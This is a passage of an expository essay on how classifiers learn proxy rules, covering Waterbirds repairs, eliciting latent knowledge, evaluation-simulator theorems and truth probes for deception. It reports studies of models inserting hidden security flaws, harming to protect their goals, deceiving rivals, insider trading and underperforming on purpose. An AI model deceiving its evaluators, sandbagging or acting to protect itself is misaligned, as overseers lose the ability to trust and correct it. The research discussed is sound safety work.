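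Beckmann and Queloz explain the method that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights. The model places each number on a circle, with 113 steps to a full turn, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It never needs a separate step for wrapping round, because the circle does this automatically. For numbers $a$ and $b$, it then scores every possible answer $c$ by roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

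Each $k$ gives a different circle, on which consecutive numbers are $k$ times as far apart as they are at $k = 1$. At $k = 1$, the right answer to 55 + 71 scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. At $k = 40$, 14 scores only −0.61, though some other wrong answers score close to 1. The model adds the scores from five circles, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

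The researchers checked this by removing the parts of the model that did this calculation and measuring how well the rest performed. They then kept only those parts to test the calculation alone. The second test matters for proxy rules because a calculation that works on its own does not depend on an unnoticed shortcut elsewhere in the network. It also gives a reason to expect correct answers on sums nobody has tried. Here one could test all 12,769 pairs of numbers, but no one could test an image classifier on every photograph of a gull.

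Larger language models do ordinary addition less tidily. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) traced arithmetic in several models to what they called a bag of heuristics. Many units each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. Beckmann and Queloz give an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which adds 36 and 59 to get 95 by combining three results. One part of the model estimates that the answer is about 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and a third works out that its last two digits are 95.

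Heuristics like these can be accurate and still make characteristic mistakes. If the third part failed, the other two could still get 95, which is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. But if the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85. A model that works this way should therefore sometimes be wrong by exactly ten. Such a method may also explain how Qwen3-32B got most of its sums right in the tests by Barman and colleagues, even though half of the carries in its written steps were wrong.

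The modular circuit also combines several partial scores, but each of its circles applies the same exact operation to every pair of numbers. A heuristic unit that responds to answers between, say, 150 and 180 helps only with those answers, and a range that no unit covers well would leave a gap. Finding the circuit therefore supports a prediction about all inputs, whereas finding some of the heuristics supports predictions only about the inputs they cover.

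### Can a patchwork amount to a concept?

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three levels of machine understanding, all based on the idea that to understand something is to grasp connections:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of a thing to one internal feature.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features to one another as facts, or keeps track of a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does with the board.
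- *Principled understanding* replaces a store of separate cases with a compact procedure that covers them all, as in modular addition.

Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, that was active when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to text in many languages and to pictures, and it reached its highest values only for the bridge. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This shows that the feature can control what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use, because the value was so far outside the normal range. Researchers also dispute how far to trust the tool that found the feature, a *sparse autoencoder*, which is an extra network trained to split activations into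 separate features. Heap and colleagues (2025) report that it can find interpretable features even in networks whose weights are random.

These levels alone do not distinguish an intended concept from a proxy. A bird classifier could have one internal feature for watery backgrounds that responds to lakes, rivers and oceans and strongly affects its classifications. It would have something like a concept of water and use it to label birds. Before claiming that a feature represents waterbirds, researchers would have to test it on gulls in forests, just as they would test the whole network.

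Most models also mix the levels. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix of mechanisms" that work in parallel, from memorised text to general procedures, with little to coordinate them. Even Othello-GPT, which tracks the board, uses rules of thumb about particular squares and seems to rely less on its board representation near the end of a game. In another case, researchers found a circuit that correctly determines whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but other parts of the model could outweigh it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its content was absurd, such as apples being institutions.

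Beckmann and Queloz do not think that heuristics rule out understanding, since people rely on them too. They think people, unlike models, can notice when a rule of thumb fails, override it, and look for a simpler principle, so they doubt that a model's good results justify the trust we would give a person with the same results. This worry about reliability is sensible, but it does not settle whether a patchwork of heuristics can be a concept.

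I think whether a patchwork of partial rules counts as having a concept depends on the concept. Addition has an exact rule that covers every case, so a patchwork with gaps falls short, however good its average score. "Waterbird" has no such rule. Herrnstein and colleagues could not list what the trees in their photographs had in common, and a birdwatcher probably recognises waterbirds from a loose collection of bills, feet, plumage and outlines. A network that used a similar collection would have as good a claim to the concept as the birdwatcher, at least if having the concept only requires sorting on the right grounds. Having many parts would not weaken that claim, but having a part that responds to the wrong thing, such as water, would.

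Real networks seem to combine the two rules. Le and colleagues trained a ResNet18, pretrained on ImageNet, on the harsher version of Waterbirds, which has no mismatched birds in its training images. The background rule would get every mismatched test image wrong, but this network correctly classified 34% of landbirds on water and 22% of waterbirds on land. It had learned something about the birds even though no training image required it to, but it still classified most mismatched images by their background. With the standard version, the figures rose to 78% and 46%, and when half the training birds of each kind were mismatched, they rose to 98% and 84%. The network trained on the standard version therefore uses evidence from both the bird and the background, and the training data affect how much each contributes.

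## Correcting the data, the labels or the training objective

The training data affect how much a network relies on the bird and how much on the background, so developers who have found a proxy can change the data. The examples, labels, objective and any written instructions make up the network's *specification*, which is everything its makers give it to convey what they want. A proxy rule often results from a gap in the specification. For example, in the harsher version of Waterbirds, where every bird matches its background, nothing in the specification favours the bird over the background.

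The standard version has 240 images that do favour the bird, and networks still lean on the background. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe one way this could happen, using a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks generalise. It concerns an idealised learner that assigns probabilities to all possible settings of the weights. After $n$ examples, such a learner favours whichever rule has the lower value of roughly

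$$n\ell + \lambda \log n$$

where $\ell$ is the rule's average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Suppose a proxy rule has an average loss 0.01 higher than the intended rule's, but a complexity 5 lower. The learner then prefers the proxy until $0.01n$ exceeds $5 \log n$, which takes about 4,170 examples. If the data contain no disagreeing cases, the two losses can be equal, and the simpler rule stays ahead however large $n$ gets. Developers don't train real networks this way, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a few disagreeing cases may not be enough.

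### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and the 56 waterbirds on land hardly affect an average over 4,795 images. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst, a method known as Group DRO (for distributionally robust optimisation):

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \max_{g}\, \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

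Here $g$ ranges over the four combinations of bird and background, and $n_g$ is the number of training images in each. In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and adjusts the model more for images from groups with higher weights.

The new objective alone raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%. It made no difference on a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the proxy was the person's sex. A large network can memorise its whole training set, which brings every group's loss close to zero and leaves the objective almost nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorisation. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

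Small groups still did worse on new images than on training images, so they also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with $C$ a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised the figure to 90.5%. After a wider search over settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% and ordinary training 63.7%. Showing the network each group equally often reached 88.0%, so rebalancing the data would have given most of the gain on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, however, where negation words are a proxy for contradiction, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while Group DRO did 11 points better.

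Group DRO requires developers to know the proxy and label it in every training example. That was easy for Waterbirds, because its creators had pasted in the backgrounds themselves.

### Guessing the groups from early errors

A network trained only briefly on Waterbirds tends to misclassify birds shown on mismatched backgrounds, so its errors can be used in place of group labels. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained one network for a limited time, then trained a second on data that repeated many times the training images the first had misclassified. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 86.7%.

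The list identified the groups only roughly. It included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the list. By my calculation from the paper's figures, over half the list consisted of waterbirds on water, where the background rule gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues think this happened because waterbirds are rare in the training set. Leaving those images out of the list lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so the method seems to correct an imbalance between the two kinds of bird as well as the reliance on the background.

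The method also needs some group labels. Developers have to decide how long to train the first network and how often to repeat its errors, and Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation images. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%. It reached 86.9% with only 119 labelled validation images, but fell to 76.0% with half as many.

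### Retraining only the last layer

The inner layers of ResNet50 turn an image into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them for each category. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced only the last layer with a new one trained on equal numbers of validation images from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%.

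| Method | Group labels needed | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All training and validation images | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images | 72.6% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation images | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |

The starting figures differ because each research team trained and tuned its own ordinary network. Average accuracy falls in every row because the average weights each group by its share of the training set, where using the background helps.

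Because the inner layers had not changed, they must already have contained enough information to tell the birds apart. That alone would not show that the original network used this information, since a new last layer, much like a probe, could use features the old one ignored. But Kirichenko and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, without retraining them, on birds against a plain grey background. A network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the usual test images scored 93.7% on the grey ones. Another, trained without any mismatched birds, scored 38.4% on the usual images and 94% on the grey ones. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.7% on the grey images, hardly better.

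They also found that a network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a gull adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and a forest subtracts 3, for a total of −1. The network then classifies the image as "landbird". Halving the weight on the background raises the total to 0.5, which corrects the classification even though the network has learned nothing more about gulls.

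So the network had learned the right feature but given it too little weight. Saying that it "learned the background instead of the bird" is therefore misleading, even though the background determines many of its answers. Judged by how it sorts new examples, the network has the intended concept on grey backgrounds but not on forest ones. Developers can correct the weights with far fewer images than they would need to teach a network what birds look like.

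The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned the bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on pictures with an easy digit above a harder image, similar to those Shah and colleagues had used to study simplicity bias. When the two halves always matched in training, the networks misclassified every picture in the worst mismatched group. With a new last layer, the networks could still identify the lower image accurately if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck.

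Retraining the last layer also did less to change a network's preference for texture over shape. It raised the share of shape-based answers on Geirhos and colleagues' test images from 21.4% to 34.0%. They had reached 81% by training a whole network on repainted photographs, so some proxy rules evidently depend on more than the last layer's weights.

### What later comparisons found

Later papers report similar figures for Group DRO on Waterbirds. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives 90.6%, and Luo and colleagues give 89.9%. Results for last-layer retraining depend more on the set-up. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) retrained the last layer of a weaker network and raised its worst-group accuracy from 51.0% to 81.2%. They used a deliberately simple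 training procedure and a different evaluation set, so their result doesn't contradict the published 92.9%, but it suggests that developers should not expect that figure from their own networks.

The benefit of retraining the last layer seems to come mostly from the balance of the retraining images. Earlier work had found that retraining helped even on images with the same imbalance as the training set, which was hard to explain. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, independently in the training and retraining sets. Retraining generally helped only when its images were better balanced than the original ones. They traced the earlier successes to procedures that had improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that were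 difficult for the network.

The method also works less well when one feature responds to both the bird and the background. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) attributes much of this mixing to a step in many image networks that averages each feature over the whole picture, and proposes training a replacement for that step along with the last layer. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical images, networks could still rely on proxies after last-layer retraining.

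*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that last-layer retraining has a worst-group accuracy of 89.7% on the standard version of Waterbirds but 48.2% on the harsher version, while Just Train Twice drops from 86.4% to 61.3%. Kirichenko and colleagues had found good bird features in a network trained on data like the harsher version, so the main obstacle may have been a lack of mismatched birds for retraining the last layer.

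*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared repairs under conditions closer to medical practice, with little data and hardly any cases where the proxy and the intended concept disagree, even in the validation set. With so few of these cases, validation accuracy was an unreliable basis for choosing settings. When the researchers clustered heatmaps to get group labels instead of using the true ones, the clustering worked poorly for complex features and very small groups.

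The most consistent method in their tests was *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, which creates the missing cases. A program alters each image just enough to change the network's classification, and a teacher judges whether the category has really changed. If the network classifies a gull as a "landbird" only because the program has replaced the sea with trees, the teacher labels the altered image "waterbird" and it is added to the training set. This method needs no group labels, but it needs a good image generator and a teacher who knows the concept. In large experiments, a second network that doesn't rely on the proxy can act as the teacher, but a developer facing a new problem would not have such a network. Bender also helped to devise this method, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

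Developers can also change how a classifier reports its predictions without changing the classifier itself. Octadion and colleagues had networks return a set of labels, and chose a threshold so that the set would contain the right label about 90% of the time. With one threshold for all images, an ordinary network's sets contained the right label for 89% of test images overall but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Separate thresholds for each group raised the latter figure to about 85% without retraining. However, the set {waterbird, landbird} always contains the right label, so this method makes the network's output reflect its uncertainty better without making it better at recognising waterbirds on land.

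### Asking which rule is meant

If no labelled example separates two rules, developers can train a classifier for each rule and ask a person which one they meant. Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn (2022) developed a method of this kind, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It uses one network with several output layers, called heads, and requires labelled training images and unlabelled images from the conditions in which the classifier will work. Training minimises

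$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i<j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i)$$

The first term makes every head $f_i$ fit the labelled images. The second term uses $I$, which measures how much one head's prediction on an unlabelled image reveals about another's, so minimising it pushes the heads towards different rules. A head could also minimise that term by predicting "landbird" for every image, so the third term keeps each head's mix of predictions reasonable. A person then labels a few images on which the heads disagree, and the developers keep the head that does best.

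Nobody has to name the proxy or label groups beforehand, but the unlabelled images must include some on which the rules disagree, such as gulls in forests. Otherwise, nothing in training pushes the heads to separate in a useful way.

Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the company Aligned AI, calls the wider problem *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept defined in a narrow setting to new situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. In one of the company's test problems, the labelled pictures show smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". The label could refer to the face or the word, and the unlabelled pictures include smiling faces marked "sad". Armstrong wants a system to find both interpretations and then ask which is right, or act cautiously until it knows.

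Very few answers may be needed. Suppose one head classifies by the bird and the other by the background, developers consider the two rules equally likely to be the intended one, and the person labelling is right 95% of the time. If this person labels a gull in a forest "waterbird", that answer is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely if the bird rule is the intended one, so the probability of that rule rises from 50% to 95%. A second such answer about another image raises it to 99.7% (odds of $19^2$, or 361 to 1). If the developers instead had random images from the Waterbirds training distribution labelled, the heads would disagree on only about one in 20, so about 40 labels would be needed to get two useful ones.

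With more rules, each question can at best rule out half of them, so three error-free answers could be enough to pick one rule out of eight. So few labels can be enough because the person is only choosing among finished classifiers. Two labels would be far too few to train a new last layer with 2,048 inputs. The person also can't choose a rule that no head has learned. If one head uses the background and the other uses the light on the feathers, the person may end up choosing the one that uses the lighting.

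### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

The Dartmouth Health study of knee X-rays by Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling (2024) shows what networks can predict when images contain many proxies. ZME Science reports that its networks predicted whether patients avoided beer with 73% accuracy, and whether they avoided refried beans with 63%. Both results were better than chance, but they are hard to judge without knowing how many patients avoided each. The networks could also identify the clinic that took an X-ray with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and the patient's race with 92.1%. Clinic, sex and race might each be related to what people eat and drink.

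The researchers tried to remove such clues, with little success. When they prevented a network from using one, it would "instead learn another it previously ignored", Hill says in Dartmouth Health's own account of the study. This is a serious problem for any repair that targets a named proxy. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) also finds that methods which penalise reliance on a proxy can fail when developers don't know the proxy in advance.

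However, the networks had no good alternative to a proxy, since the bones of a knee presumably contain no information about beer. Blocking one proxy would leave only others. A bird classifier that cannot use the background, by contrast, can still use the bird. Most medical tasks probably fall somewhere in between, with a real sign of disease that is harder to detect than the clinic the data came from. Developers would do well to find out whether anyone can do the task from the input without relying on a proxy before they try to repair a classifier.

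### Giving rules or reasons

Developers can give a language model part of its specification in words, including which rule they intend. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that most current alignment methods still work by changing the training data, even when they start from written principles. The principles are turned into more training examples, and the model may still generalise from those in a way nobody intended.

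Anthropic addresses this problem in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The constitution mostly explains reasons instead of listing rules, though it keeps a few firm rules for especially high-stakes cases. One example it discusses is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional topic. A model trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the user might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about the user, and it could then act on that trait in conversations about any topic.

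In most conversations, concern for the person and self-protection would both lead the model to recommend help. In unusual cases the two motives would lead to different answers, and a rigid rule rewards the self-protective one. Training on the rule would be like labelling a few gulls photographed in forests "landbird".

Narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a set of unrelated questions. This effect disappeared when the users in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a security class. The code was the same, so the stated reason changed what the model learned from it.

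*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) tests whether an explanation can determine which of two rules a model learns. The researchers first trained models on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to brie. The documents attributed these preferences to pro-American values for some models and to a concern for affordability for others. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same examples of the cheese preferences. Models given the pro-American explanation became more pro-American on other subjects, and those given the affordability explanation became more concerned with affordability.

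The same paper applies the method to scenarios in which a model can do harm to protect itself or its goals. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did so 54% of the time without the explanatory documents and 7% with them. Training the model instead to reason about written policies before answering resulted in a rate of 14%. *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) comes closer to comparing training on reasons with training on examples alone. Training a model on good responses to scenarios much like those in the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the responses to also discuss the model's values and reasons reduced the rate to 3%.

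*Model Spec Midtraining* found that explaining the values behind rules improved generalisation, but that specific guidance worked better than general guidance. In the earlier *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Sandipan Kundu and colleagues trained models on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Large models became less likely to express a desire for power or self-preservation, though their instructions mentioned neither. A longer list of specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

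These results are fairly good evidence for giving reasons along with specific guidance, but weak evidence for replacing the guidance with reasons. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic or people working with it. Responses that include reasons also give a model more text to learn from, which might account for some of the gain. A model could also learn to recite reasons that have little to do with its choices, much as Qwen3-32B wrote out steps of addition that seldom led to its answers. The cheese experiment is less open to that objection because it measured the models' preferences on new subjects, not how well they explained them.

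## Judging classifiers of truth when the labels cannot be checked

To correct a bird classifier, developers need someone who can look at a gull in a forest and label it "waterbird". For a classifier that sorts statements into true and false, there may be nobody who can supply the labels needed to correct it. Developers want it to identify true statements, but they train it on an evaluator's verdicts, so the proxy "what the evaluator would call true" fits every label. This proxy differs from the truth only where the evaluator is wrong, and the evaluator will mislabel those statements.

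More labels from the same evaluator cannot fix this. Two labels were enough to choose between a bird rule and a background rule because the labeller was right about gulls in forests 95% of the time. But when the evaluator's opinion differs from the truth, the evaluator's label is wrong by definition, so every such label is evidence for the proxy. The problem is worst when a model knows more than its evaluator, which is also when people would most like to ask it questions.

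### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and gave its standard example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes a camera's video and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. People then pick plans whose predicted video looks good. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond but the camera still shows it. A predictor that forecasts this video correctly almost certainly contains some information about the tampering, so the developers train a second part, the *reporter*, to answer questions from the predictor's internal computations. They train it on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure whether the diamond is still there.

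At least two reporters would get all of those questions right. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would conclude. If the diamond is gone and the video looks normal, the translator's answer is "no" and the simulator's is "yes". Both have the same loss on the training questions, but if people made even a few predictable mistakes in the labels, the simulator would have the lower loss because it would reproduce those mistakes.

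Giving the evaluators AI assistants could let them label harder scenarios, but Christiano and colleagues expect this to help only up to a point. Training might give the predictor knowledge that scientists with AI assistants could not work out using the same amount of computing. A classifier that simulates the best-informed human would then still fail on plans that exploit that knowledge.

### Honest answers and truthful answers

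*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically using *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show which facts affect which others, what an agent sees before it decides, and what its reward depends on. In one example, an agent answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the agent can make a good guess about it. But if the evaluator has only the same measurements, no arrow can run from sunshine to the reward. Sunshine is then *latent* for the evaluator, and training cannot directly reward correct answers about it.

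Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it matches the world and *honest* if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. An answer $y$ about a variable $Y$ is honest if

$$\Pr_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every other value } \hat{y}$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes and $\Pr_A$ stands for its own probabilities. A football referee who trusts linesmen with 99% accuracy will occasionally repeat a wrong call, which is honest but untruthful. So is the ruling of a referee who overrules a correct linesman because of a false belief that the linesman took a bribe. The first referee lacked information and the second had a bad model of the world.

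They prove in their first theorem that honesty and truthfulness coincide when both of these things are present. The theorem builds on a result by Richens and Everitt, who showed that in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that adapts nearly perfectly to every change in conditions must have a nearly accurate causal model. If the agent's observations settle the value of $Y$, an accurate model gives the true value a probability of 1. A close enough approximation gives the true value a probability above ½, so the agent's best guess is true, and rewarding such an agent for true answers also rewards it for honest ones.

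### What follows from the evaluator's mistakes

In the remaining case, the reward depends on an evaluator who can be wrong. Suppose an agent judges whether computer programs are correct, and earns a point whenever its answer matches an engineer's. The engineer always approves programs with a certain subtle bug. An agent that recognises both the bug and the engineer's habit earns a point for calling such a program correct and nothing for calling it incorrect, so any agent that earns as much as possible will give the engineer's verdict. The second theorem is that every fully capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, and its proof is essentially this argument. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*.

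An agent can match the engineer's verdicts more often than an honest agent that spots every bug only if the engineer's mistakes are predictable. If the engineer misjudged a random tenth of the programs, the honest agent would match 90% of the verdicts, and no agent could do better, because it could not tell which programs the engineer had misjudged.

The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. Its proof compares two ways of scoring an answer $D$:

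$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D = y^{*} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \tilde{U} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D = E \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $y^{*}$ is the most probable value given what the agent sees, and $E$ is the evaluator's verdict. In training the two always agree, so the same behaviour is best under both scores. An agent that maximises $\tilde{U}$ everywhere therefore has a perfect training record. Once conditions change and the evaluator starts making mistakes, it gives the mistaken verdicts. A training strategy that might return any agent with a perfect record might return this one. (The lemma behind this step covers goals in general, and is one way of stating the problem of goal misgeneralisation.)

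### What could favour the honest agent

The theorem applies only to training strategies that are *indifferent* between agents that are equally capable in training, which means that, as far as the developers know, training could produce any of them. The conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption. The theorem's contribution is to prove that the evaluation simulator is always one of the candidates, but it gives no probability that training will produce one. The paper's abstract mentions strategies that depend only on the agent's behaviour but omits the indifference condition, which makes the result sound stronger than it is.

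Real training methods usually favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained always used the simple feature, although rules based on the complex ones fitted just as well or better. An inductive bias could likewise favour the honest agent, and the theorem would not apply to developers who had good evidence of such a bias. But the bias could also favour the simulator. Language models start by learning to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so human opinion may be at least as easy for a model to extract as the truth.

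Christiano and colleagues tried to create a helpful bias on purpose, by adding a penalty to the loss that the simulator would find harder to avoid. For each penalty they then looked for a situation in which it would fail:

| What to penalise | Why the translator might win | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor may be so large that translating it is more complex still |
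| Computing time | A simulator has to work through that reasoning for every question | Human reasoning about the training scenarios may be cheap to simulate |
| Use of the predictor's final steps | A simulator needs the finished video | What people will believe may be settled before what actually happens |
| Inconsistency between scenarios | A simulator considers each scenario separately | A reporter could learn to give false answers that are consistent |

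Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The idea fails if a reporter uses that state only to pick randomly among stories a person would find plausible.

These counterexamples show that no penalty on the list works in every case. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however the predictor reasoned, so they rejected any proposal that could conceivably fail. They thought penalties on computing time were more promising than the others, and that training on easy questions might work in practice. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

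Evidence from inside the model could also decide the matter. In the theorem, feedback depends on the agent's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest, as future work, that if developers could read a model's beliefs from its activations, they could reward it when its answers matched those beliefs. This would need a probe for truth, which is also a classifier that someone has to train on labelled examples.

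### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two kinds of truth probe. One kind, from Azaria and Mitchell, learns from simple statements that people have labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". Levinstein and Herrmann ran the statements through Meta's language model LLaMA 30b and trained small networks to predict the labels from its activations. They tested each probe on a topic it had not been trained on, which seems a fair way to check whether it had learned something about truth in general. On scientific facts, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer.

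Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On negated facts the probes were right only 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Probes that simply ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, so these probes had learned a more complicated rule. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes, adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably found some other feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

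Later work on negation was more encouraging. Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with something that depends on whether the sentence is negated, and that training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two. This is the usual remedy of adding cases where the concept and the proxy disagree, and we can use it here because anyone can label a negated fact.

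### When "true" and "prescribed" have the same labels

A probe can do much worse than guessing and still detect something closely related to the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this happens in a game where a language model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1. The game rewards the model for telling an ally the bit and telling a rival the opposite.

| | Ally, bit is 1 | Ally, bit is 0 | Rival, bit is 1 | Rival, bit is 0 |
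|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a developer trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model behaves well. The labels for "true bit" and "prescribed answer" are identical there, so training on either produces exactly the same probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. Now test the probe on rivals. Let $s_1$ be its score for a random rival trial in which the true bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score for one in which the true bit is 0. Its AUC as a detector of the true bit is

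$$a = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

To measure the same probe as a detector of the prescribed answer, one swaps the two groups, since the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0:

$$P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_0 = s_1) = 1 - a$$

So the two AUCs always add up to one. This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model is doing.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B on the game until it gave rivals the wrong answer every time. Across three training runs, probes trained on allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials and therefore, by the identity, 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 for the true bit on the same layer and test trials. Without these other results, the 0.006 could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped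 representing it.

Reversing the ally-trained probe's predictions would also give a high score on rivals, but the reversed probe would probably fail on allies. The mixed probe had to fit both groups. The true bit is the XOR of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role, and no weighted sum of those two can fit both groups, so the activations must contain some further information about the bit.

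The identity does not determine which of the two a given probe tracks. Two other models ended up giving rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on their ally conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials. In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B several differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. With one wording, a probe trained on that wording and a probe trained on a different one were both 100% accurate on allies, so they would have scored equally on an ordinary held-out test, but on rivals they scored 0.080 and 0.986.

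The mixed probes' score of 1.000 also has limits as evidence. These probes trained on about twice as many examples as the others, including labelled cases of deception, which nobody would have for a model whose deception was undiscovered. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probes may have been detecting a copy of it carried over from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe on a version of Gemma was then no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. That is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models deceived rivals reliably in this version. A perfect score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. When Jayabahu pushed the trained Gemma model's activations along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 in 1,000 of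 its answers to rivals became truthful.

Probes can also miss information that is present in less artificial settings. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-play scenarios involving deception and tested them on concealed insider trading and deliberately poor performance, where they had AUCs of 0.706 and 0.606. Restricting the same training to about 15 well-chosen directions in the activations raised these to 0.929 and 0.832. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar problem in bird classifiers, which had good features but gave them the wrong weights. However, choosing the directions required labelled examples of the new kinds of deception. When a language model chose them from descriptions instead, the AUCs were 0.881 and 0.662.

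### Likelihood, persona and compliance

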